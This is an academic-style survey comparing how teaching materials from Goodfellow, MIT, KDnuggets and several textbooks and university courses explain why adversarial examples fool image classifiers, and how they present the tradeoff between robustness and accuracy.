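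The Berkeley slides also include a demonstration about distance, in which Goodfellow applies three changes to an MNIST digit, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. One turns the digit into a different digit, one adds random noise but leaves it readable, and one turns it into something that is not a digit. He remarks that 3.96 is small and that "We typically use 7!" The 7 comes from FGSM at his usual budget, which moves each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 and so gives an L2 norm of 0.25 × √784 = 7.

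In the 2018 keynote he adds that the closest pair of different digits he found, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). His usual attack moves a digit more than twice that far, while changing no pixel by more than a quarter of its range. The comparison is a vivid way to teach the effect of having many inputs, but it is about distances between images, so it holds for every model, linear or not.

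### MIT teaching before May 2019

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) is a set of notes from a class in MIT's course 6.883 on 14 March 2018. Mądry gave the lecture, and Belyaeva and other students took the notes. Andrew Ilyas and Dimitris Tsipras, two of the researchers who proposed the feature account, later revised them. The revised notes cite a paper from February 2019, so they are at most a few months older than that account.

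The notes derive the shift ε‖w‖₁ for a linear model and observe that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. They then introduce Goodfellow's explanation as "one hypothesis", which is closer to the wording of the 2014 paper than Goodfellow's own teaching is. A few pages later they discourage using FGSM because it works only if the gradient at an image predicts how the model behaves nearby, which it often does not. This is also an objection to the linearity hypothesis, though the notes do not mention that.

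The notes' own explanation starts from the training objective. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on inputs from a fixed distribution, without accounting for an attacker. The notes call resistance to adversarial perturbations "completely orthogonal" to this objective and conclude that vulnerability should not surprise anyone.

This explains why ordinary training need not produce a robust model, but not why it so regularly produces a vulnerable one. If robustness were unrelated to the objective, some accurate networks should turn out robust by luck, as they do in Nakkiran's task with black and white squares when the labels are correct. The feature account, unlike the notes, gives a reason to expect vulnerable networks.

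In their December 2018 NeurIPS tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter title a slide "Where Do Adversarial Examples Come From?" They answer that an attacker can search for a perturbation with the same gradient descent that training uses to find weights. This explains why adversarial examples are easy to search for, but not why there is an error so close to the original image.

They also describe adversarial noise as a "needle in a haystack", which is apt in that a random search almost never finds the right direction. This description and Goodfellow's maps can both be accurate, even though errors fill half of a square in the maps. A flat boundary can pass close to an image and have errors all along its far side, while very few of the thousands of directions from the image lead straight to the boundary.

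In the tutorial, Mądry and Kolter use the idea behind the feature account to explain why adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unmodified images. Following Tsipras and colleagues, they say that in standard training "all correlation is good correlation", even when the result is a non-robust "meta-feature". The feature account of May 2019 used similar reasoning to explain why adversarial examples exist.

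Zhang's (2020) talk *Adversarial Robustness*, based on the tutorial's online notes, covers linear models before adversarial examples and adversarial training. That order makes sense for beginners because the best attack on a linear model has an exact formula. A teacher can use this order without accepting that linearity is what makes deep networks vulnerable.

### MIT teaching after the feature account

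Ilyas and colleagues introduced the feature account to general readers in May 2019 on the group's blog, Gradient Science. They contrast it with the "prevailing view" that adversarial examples come from "quirks" of the models. They also mention researchers who attributed these examples to the finite number of training samples.

Ilyas and colleagues begin with a fable about aliens called Nets, who live on the planet Erm. A Net's social rank depends on sorting 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories. The images come from a secret dataset called See-Far, which sounds like CIFAR. "Erm" is the abbreviation of empirical risk minimization, which means training a model to minimize its average loss. The Nets can see only these images. They learn whatever patterns help them sort, and have no reason to prefer the ones a human would notice.

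The fable explains well why a pattern that looks meaningless to people might still be worth learning. Experiments are needed to test its assumptions that such patterns exist in photographs and that attackers exploit them.

Three months later, in the Distill discussion, Engstrom and colleagues clarified that adversarial examples can also be bugs and need not come purely from the dataset. Not all of the group's later summaries include this clarification. In the abstract of the NeurIPS proceedings version, from the end of 2019, Ilyas and colleagues still claim that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features". Someone who reads only the abstract would not learn that some adversarial examples have another source.

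Mądry gave a lecture called "Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment" for MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. An outline by Class Central, a course directory, contrasts a "human perspective" on perturbations with an "ML perspective" and ends with the heading "Adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in the data". That heading includes neither of the two clarifications, though he could have added them aloud. The outline is also undated, so the lecture may have come before the Distill replies.

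Santurkar (2020) taught the MIT tutorial *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment* on 23 July 2020. In her description of it, she attributes brittleness "largely" to models solving classification tasks "quite differently from humans". "Largely" allows for other causes, and the claim is broader than the feature account because a network that relies on a useless quirk also solves the task differently from humans. Her wording is therefore easier to defend, but it hides the distinction between features and bugs that the Distill discussion was about.

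Students in the tutorial made their own adversarial perturbations and used them to inspect the features that models rely on. A perturbation made by following the gradient shows what a network responds to, but it cannot show whether that response helps on natural images. The earlier example network, which scored images by r + 20q, responds strongly to q, and an attack would reveal this even though q is zero on every natural image.

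In a related demonstration in 2018, Mądry and Kolter altered images to look more like a "bird" or a "primate" to an ordinary network and to an adversarially trained one, to show that people can make more sense of the robust network. This supports the claim that robust networks use patterns people recognise, which is separate from the claim that the unrecognisable patterns in the ordinary network also predict the label.

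Retraining on D_det is a much better test of that claim, but only for perturbations made with a standard attack. A class could show this limit by repeating the experiment with Nakkiran's modified attack.

### A popular account of boundary tilting

KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) also introduces general readers to boundary tilting, using a linear support vector machine that distinguishes 2s from 3s in MNIST. Most of a linear classifier's capacity comes from being able to tilt its boundary away from the one midway between the two class averages.

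The article's "short answer" is that overfitting causes the tilt, and it concludes that standard regularisation can control vulnerability. Goodfellow teaches almost the opposite. His list of myths includes the idea that standard regularisation could easily solve the problem, and his Berkeley slides list weight decay among the failed defences.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the 2018 keynote, Goodfellow accepts that strong enough weight decay eventually makes a model robust, but greatly reduces its accuracy. The KDnuggets article concerns linear classifiers, where the effect of regularisation on the tilt is easy to see. However, its short answer omits Tanay and Griffin's finding that even a well-regularised linear classifier can be vulnerable.

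### Accuracy as a benefit and as a cost

Until 2017, Goodfellow presented adversarial training as a way to make models more accurate on ordinary inputs. His abstract for a January 2017 Stanford seminar, which has the same title as the Berkeley lecture, repeats the point. By 2018, both he and the MIT group taught that making a model robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

| Teaching | Date | Effect of robust training on standard accuracy |
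|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow's KDnuggets article | Undated | Reduces test error; improved the best MNIST result |
| *Deep Learning* | 2016 | Can reduce error on the original test set |
| Goodfellow at Berkeley | October 2016 | Acts as a regulariser; no cost mentioned |
| Goodfellow at Stanford | January 2017 | Can improve performance on natural data |
| Mądry and colleagues, course notes | March 2018, later revised | Small networks lose accuracy; large ones can be robust and accurate |
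| Goodfellow's keynote | June 2018 | The strongest defences tend to reduce accuracy |
| Mądry and Kolter | December 2018 | A tradeoff "can exist" |

The linearity hypothesis did not change during this time, so it cannot explain why the lesson changed. The early claims are based largely on MNIST and weak attacks, and the later ones on harder images and stronger attacks.

In his keynote, Goodfellow treats whether to accept lower accuracy on clean images in exchange for robustness as a practical choice. On ImageNet, he compares an undefended network with one trained by adversarial logit pairing, which encourages a network to give similar class scores to an image and its altered copy. The defended network is less accurate on clean images, and he calculates that it is the better choice only if more than about 7.1% of inputs are adversarial. At that rate there are 13 clean inputs for every adversarial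 one, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on clean images must be offset by a gain of 13 points on adversarial ones. He warns that a better attack could lower the accuracy of either network, which would change the threshold.

The MIT material is less consistent. According to the course notes, a large enough network can be both robust and accurate. Nine months later, Mądry and Kolter showed a "consistent" gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The two claims differ partly in what they count as accurate, since a network can be accurate compared with other robust networks and still be less accurate than the same architecture with ordinary training.

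Mądry and Kolter title their slide on the subject "Adversarial Robustness is Not Free", but they qualify the claim in the points below it: robust training is harder and needs larger models, more data "might be required", and standard performance "might" suffer. The theorem they cite concerns one constructed task, so it supports only the qualified version of the claim.

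## What textbooks and university courses present as settled

Teachers who did not propose any of the explanations have less reason to favour one. In a sample of two books and five universities' slide sets, both books and one slide set explain why adversarial examples exist. The other four sets give no specific cause. We chose material that was easy to find, so we can't tell from it how common each approach is.

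*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) has a chapter on adversarial examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book for researchers and graduate students that grew out of teaching material, has two. *Adversarial Attacks*, a tutorial by Hamm and Mehra from Tulane University, covers causes, defences and guarantees.

The other slides come from general courses. Jeong, Tack and Kim wrote *Robustness* for a deep-learning course at KAIST in South Korea. Jia (2024) used *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* to teach at the University of Southern California, and Gokhale used *Robustness of Neural Networks* at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. A University of Pennsylvania course on trustworthy machine learning includes a lecture on attacks that uses slides from Mądry and Kolter.

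| Teaching material | Date | Cause of adversarial examples | How firmly | Loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Zech | 2025 | High input dimension; gaps in the data | As possible causes | Not discussed |
| Zhao | 2026 | Many small changes that add up; perhaps concentration | Asserted, with a condition | Unavoidable for some distributions |
| Hamm and Mehra | Undated, cites work up to 2020 | Poor generalization | As one of several views | Stated as a fact |
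| Gokhale | Undated, after autumn 2024 | Only a general one: test data differ from training data | Asserted for failures in general | Not discussed |
| Jia | April 2024 | None | – | Not discussed |
| Penn lecture on attacks | Spring 2024 | None | – | Not discussed |
| Jeong and colleagues, slides on attacks | Undated, cites work from 2021 | None | – | Not discussed |

The last two rows cover only how the courses teach attacks. Both courses teach defences separately, and a loss of accuracy would usually come up there.

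### The linear argument in two books

Petersen and Zech start from a linear classifier that labels an input by the sign of w·x. They change the input to

$$x'=x-\frac{2\,|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

This negates the score, so the label flips, and no input value changes by more than 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁. They argue that this change is small in high dimensions if w points in a random direction and x has a moderate L2 norm. They call high dimension "a potential cause" of adversarial examples.

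The condition on the L2 norm matters because the L2 norm, or length, of a photograph grows with the square root of the number of colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after subtracting the average colour. A random w of length 1 has an L1 norm of about 44 in 3,072 dimensions. Since |w·x| cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, the argument guarantees only that the attacker doesn't need to change any colour value by more than 2 × 14/44, or about 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 1. For an image with 150,528 colour values and the same contrast, the limit is still 0.63, because the image's length and the L1 norm of w both grow sevenfold.

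The change needed to reverse the score is small only if the score is far below its largest possible value. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the score is typically about 0.25 and a change of about 3/255 is enough, but a classifier with such weights has learned nothing. In Tanay and Griffin's task with half-black and half-white images, the trained weights match the images so well that there are no adversarial examples. "Potential" is therefore the right word, because high dimension can contribute to vulnerability but is not enough to cause it.

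Petersen and Zech extend the argument to a network Φ made of rectified linear units. They prove that an adversarial example exists at a distance of just over |Φ(x)|/‖∇Φ(x)‖ if the network is exactly linear over that distance and a person would give every input within it the same label. The theorem makes explicit the assumption that Goodfellow and colleagues made in 2014 when they moved from linear models to deep ones. The chapter does not measure how often real networks satisfy this assumption. In their preface, Petersen and Zech say they favoured mathematical results over empirical research.

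Zhao gives the linear argument for every standard way of measuring the perturbation. If g is the gradient of the loss, the largest rise that a linear approximation predicts is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For the L-infinity norm, q is 1 and the formula gives the sum over all inputs. For the L1 norm, which limits the total change across all inputs, q is infinite and only the largest entry of the gradient counts. If every entry is 0.01, an attacker who may change each of 3,072 values by 8/255 raises the loss by 0.96, while an attacker limited to a total change of 1 raises it by 0.01, however many inputs there are. How much high dimension helps an attacker therefore depends partly on the choice of norm.

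Zhao calls the L-infinity calculation "the cleanest explanation" of why adversarial examples are not just numerical accidents. The next sentence adds the condition that the model relies on many weak features. A reader could easily miss this condition, but most of the dispute is about it, since nobody doubts the arithmetic.

The mention of weak features also brings the linear argument close to the feature account. Zhao mentions "predictive but nonrobust features" and asks whether robust training can avoid losing them. But the chapter's reference list includes neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Tsipras and colleagues. Readers learn the term, but they don't learn about the experiment in which a network learned from mislabelled adversarial images, or about the objections to it.

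### Concentration of measure with a warning

Zhao is the only one of these teachers to present the argument from concentration of measure in detail. The main theorem concerns a set of errors E that covers at least half of a sphere in d dimensions. If E_r is everything within a distance r of an error, then

$$\mu(E_r)\ge 1-2e^{-c\,d\,r^2}$$

where μ is the share of the sphere and c is a constant. A classifier that is wrong on half the sphere is useless, so this theorem alone does not apply to accurate ones. For them Zhao adds an informal bound, in which the distance to an error is on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√d for a classifier with accuracy p. This matches the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues.

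Zhao warns students against concluding that adversarial examples are inevitable, because photographs are not evenly spread over a sphere, people do not judge similarity by a mathematical norm, and real data may lie near a structured manifold. The book's answer to whether concentration explains adversarial examples in practice is "likely not by itself". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier by measuring how widely real images are spread.

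Zhao also teaches the kind of result that Bubeck and colleagues proved, in which a robust classifier exists but is too hard to compute. Such results help students separate the question of whether adversarial examples are avoidable from that of why current training doesn't avoid them.

### A definition with no place for hidden patterns

Zhao counts as adversarial any input within the perturbation budget that the classifier labels incorrectly. Petersen and Zech use a stricter definition based on a ground-truth classifier g, which represents a person's judgement and can also label an image as belonging to neither class. They count an altered input as adversarial only if g assigns it the same class as the original, and the trained classifier h labels the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly.

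They then ask whether h always chooses the most probable label on the data, and whether the data cover every input that a person would assign to a class.

| Classifier | Data cover all relevant inputs | Data leave gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most probable label | No adversarial examples | Possible in the gaps |
| Sometimes does not | Possible, but not certain | Possible in the data and in the gaps |

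Petersen and Zech illustrate the upper right case with data on a straight line and a tilted boundary that still classifies every point on the line correctly. Tanay and Griffin described this as boundary tilting, though Petersen and Zech do not use the name.

The upper left case conflicts with the feature account. In the Gaussian example with two equally informative coordinates, the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. If an attacker lowers the second coordinate of the point (1, 0.1) by 0.25, this sum falls from 2 to −0.5 and the other class becomes 73% likely. For Ilyas and colleagues, this is a typical adversarial example, because the attacker has reversed a predictive pattern that a person might not notice.

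Under Petersen and Zech's definition, the perturbed point is not an adversarial example. Normally distributed data cover the whole plane, and g must agree with the most probable label wherever there are data, so the true class has changed along with the prediction. But g is also meant to represent a person, and someone who sees only the first coordinate would keep the original label. These two requirements conflict whenever the data contain predictive patterns that people cannot see.

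For photographs, Petersen and Zech avoid this conflict by treating the altered image as outside the data, since it is no longer an ordinary photograph. Only human judgement then determines its true class. This approach is reasonable, but it does not address whether the attacker's pattern helps to classify natural images, which the D_det experiment was designed to test.

### Poor generalization and changed data

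Hamm and Mehra answer the question "Why do they exist?" with a drawing of a three-class problem. It shows the true boundary between the classes and the boundary the model has learned, with adversarial examples in the region where the two differ. Hamm and Mehra describe the problem as roughly one of generalization and cite the paper by Ford and colleagues on errors in noise. They add that "other views exist too" but don't name any.

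Later in the same slides, they narrow this answer. Following Stutz, Hein and Schiele, they distinguish adversarial examples on the data manifold from those off it. They conclude that the ones on the manifold are a problem of generalization, but that typical adversarial examples lie off it. A student who remembers only the opening answer would wrongly apply it to the typical ones.

They use a 2020 method called dual manifold adversarial training to show that the two groups differ. It attacks each training image in two ways, by changing its pixels and by changing the short list of numbers that a generator turns into the image. Training against only one kind of attack did not protect a network against the other, while training against both improved robustness to both. This result is compatible with separate causes but isn't strong evidence for them, because adversarial training often fails to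 protect against attacks it did not include.

Hamm and Mehra also blame the standard assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. In their summary, a tiny change can push an example out of the distribution, "making it adversarial". That is not enough to explain adversarial examples, because random noise also takes an image out of the distribution but rarely causes errors. An explanation also has to account for the direction of the change.

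Gokhale builds a whole lecture around the same assumption. The examples include objects in odd poses, blurred pictures and misleading backgrounds. If a network has seen mallards only on water and penguins only on snow, it may label a mallard on snow "penguin". The background predicts the label in the training data but fails to elsewhere, which resembles the superficial correlations that Hendrycks and Gilmer described in the Distill discussion. The example does not show why an invisible change to an image would also cause a wrong label.

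Gokhale does separate the two problems later, describing adversarial examples as the work of an algorithm and the other failures as natural, and stresses on one slide that adversarial noise is "NOT random". Another lecture from Gokhale's course covers attacks and defences at more length, but its slides don't give a specific cause either. Slides are an incomplete record, though, because both of Gokhale's sets leave space for handwritten notes and any teacher may discuss causes aloud.

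### Attacks without a cause

The Penn lecture defines a network as robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within the budget. The slide marks failures of this test with the word "bug!" Software engineers use the word this way, for any violation of a specification, which suits a course that later teaches formal verification. In this sense every adversarial example is a bug, including those that Ilyas and colleagues trace to predictive features. Students who later read the Distill discussion will find "bug" used in a much narrower sense.

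Both Jia and the Penn lecturer teach that adding random noise to the training images is not an effective defence. Jia explains that training with random noise covers a few points around each image, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Jia also teaches that generating adversarial examples once and retraining on them is not enough, because the attacker can make new ones against the retrained network. Adversarial training therefore has to repeat the attack as the network changes.

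Jia introduces FGSM as optimal for a linear model and approximate for a neural network. This is a sound way to teach the attack because it uses linearity to find errors without claiming that linearity causes them. But the slides present FGSM as the attack to use in adversarial training and omit Hamm and Mehra's warning that networks trained this way may not resist PGD. Jia also opens by asking whether models learn shortcuts instead of solving the task. That question could lead to the feature account, but the slides do not return to it when they explain perturbations.

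Jeong and colleagues also derive FGSM from a linear approximation, and ask students why taking the sign of the gradient increases the loss the most. They spend more time on how to tell a real defence from a false one. Their main example is a 2018 study in which Athalye and colleagues broke six of nine recent defences completely and one partly. Only the two based on adversarial training withstood the attacks. The broken defences had hidden the gradient, for instance by adding a step with no usable gradient or by making the computation random, which stopped gradient-based attacks without eliminating adversarial examples.

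Students can also apply this lesson to explanations, because a weak attack can make a supposed cause look important just as it can make a defence look good. Some experiments on causes measure vulnerability only with FGSM, a weak attack, including the 2020 comparison in which Li, Fan and colleagues replaced a network's final layer.

### How courses teach the loss of accuracy

Zhao presents the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy as a theorem about some distributions, not as a general law. The example is a task from Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and many weak ones. Elsewhere in the book, Zhao writes only that adversarial training "can reduce" standard accuracy and calls this a common empirical pattern.

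The example leaves out the size of the loss, which depends on how often the strong feature matches the label. Zhao says only that they match "with high probability", so a student could understand the theorem and still not know whether to expect a large or small loss on photographs.

Hamm and Mehra are less guarded. They write, "There is an accuracy-robustness tradeoff," and list lower accuracy on unmodified images as a disadvantage of adversarial training. Their evidence is a comparison by Su, Zhang and colleagues of 18 ImageNet networks, none trained for robustness, rather than a derivation from a constructed task.

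They also teach a formula from the 2019 paper that introduced TRADES:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues at a budget of 8/255 illustrate the formula.

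| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.80% | 92.20% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial | 20.43% | 37.64% | 58.07% |

Adversarial training added 12.6 points of natural error and removed 54.6 points of boundary error. The formula describes this tradeoff but does not make it necessary, because a perfectly accurate and robust classifier would have zero error of both kinds. Students who are taught the formula as a tradeoff might easily think it proves that the tradeoff is unavoidable.

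Petersen and Zech do not discuss the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, but one of their theorems is relevant to it. They prove that, for any correctly labeled training set, some network classifies every training point correctly and has no adversarial examples within half the distance between the closest two points of different classes. Yang and colleagues used the same half-distance in 2020 to argue that robustness and accuracy are compatible. Neither the theorem nor their argument guarantees anything about new images. The network's width also grows with the number of inputs times the number of training points, which is about 154 million for a training set the size of CIFAR-10.

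### What the date and the type of material predict

In this small sample, the explanation given depends more on the type of material than on its age. Both books, from 2025 and 2026, rely mainly on a version of the linear argument of 2014, while only one of the five sets of slides gives a specific cause. Hamm and Mehra, whose slides cite nothing after 2020, base their main answer on a 2019 paper, which is newer than the argument in the books. The books probably favor the linear argument because it has a short proof, which suits a mathematical text, whereas the feature account depends on experiments that a reader cannot check with pen and paper.

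None of these teachers discusses the D_det experiment, the Distill objections or superposition when explaining why adversarial examples exist, although Zhao covers superposition in a separate chapter. Students may therefore learn one cause without learning that researchers have tested others.

The wording in textbooks and courses is often more cautious than the choice of material. The phrases "A potential cause" and "Other views exist too" are appropriate, since Gorton and Lewis in 2025 and Salvatore and colleagues in 2026 found no consensus in the field. But students who read that other views exist still need evidence to compare them.

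Transfer would be a good place to start, because it counted against the earliest explanation and still separates flaws of one network from patterns that many networks learn. Petersen and Zech say that they leave it out. The Penn lecturer lists it among the "intriguing properties" of neural networks. Jeong and colleagues teach it as a method of attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on an online service's answers and then uses it to make adversarial examples that fool the service. They show that this worked against Amazon and Google systems, but their slides on attacks do not explain why two separately trained models should make the same mistake.
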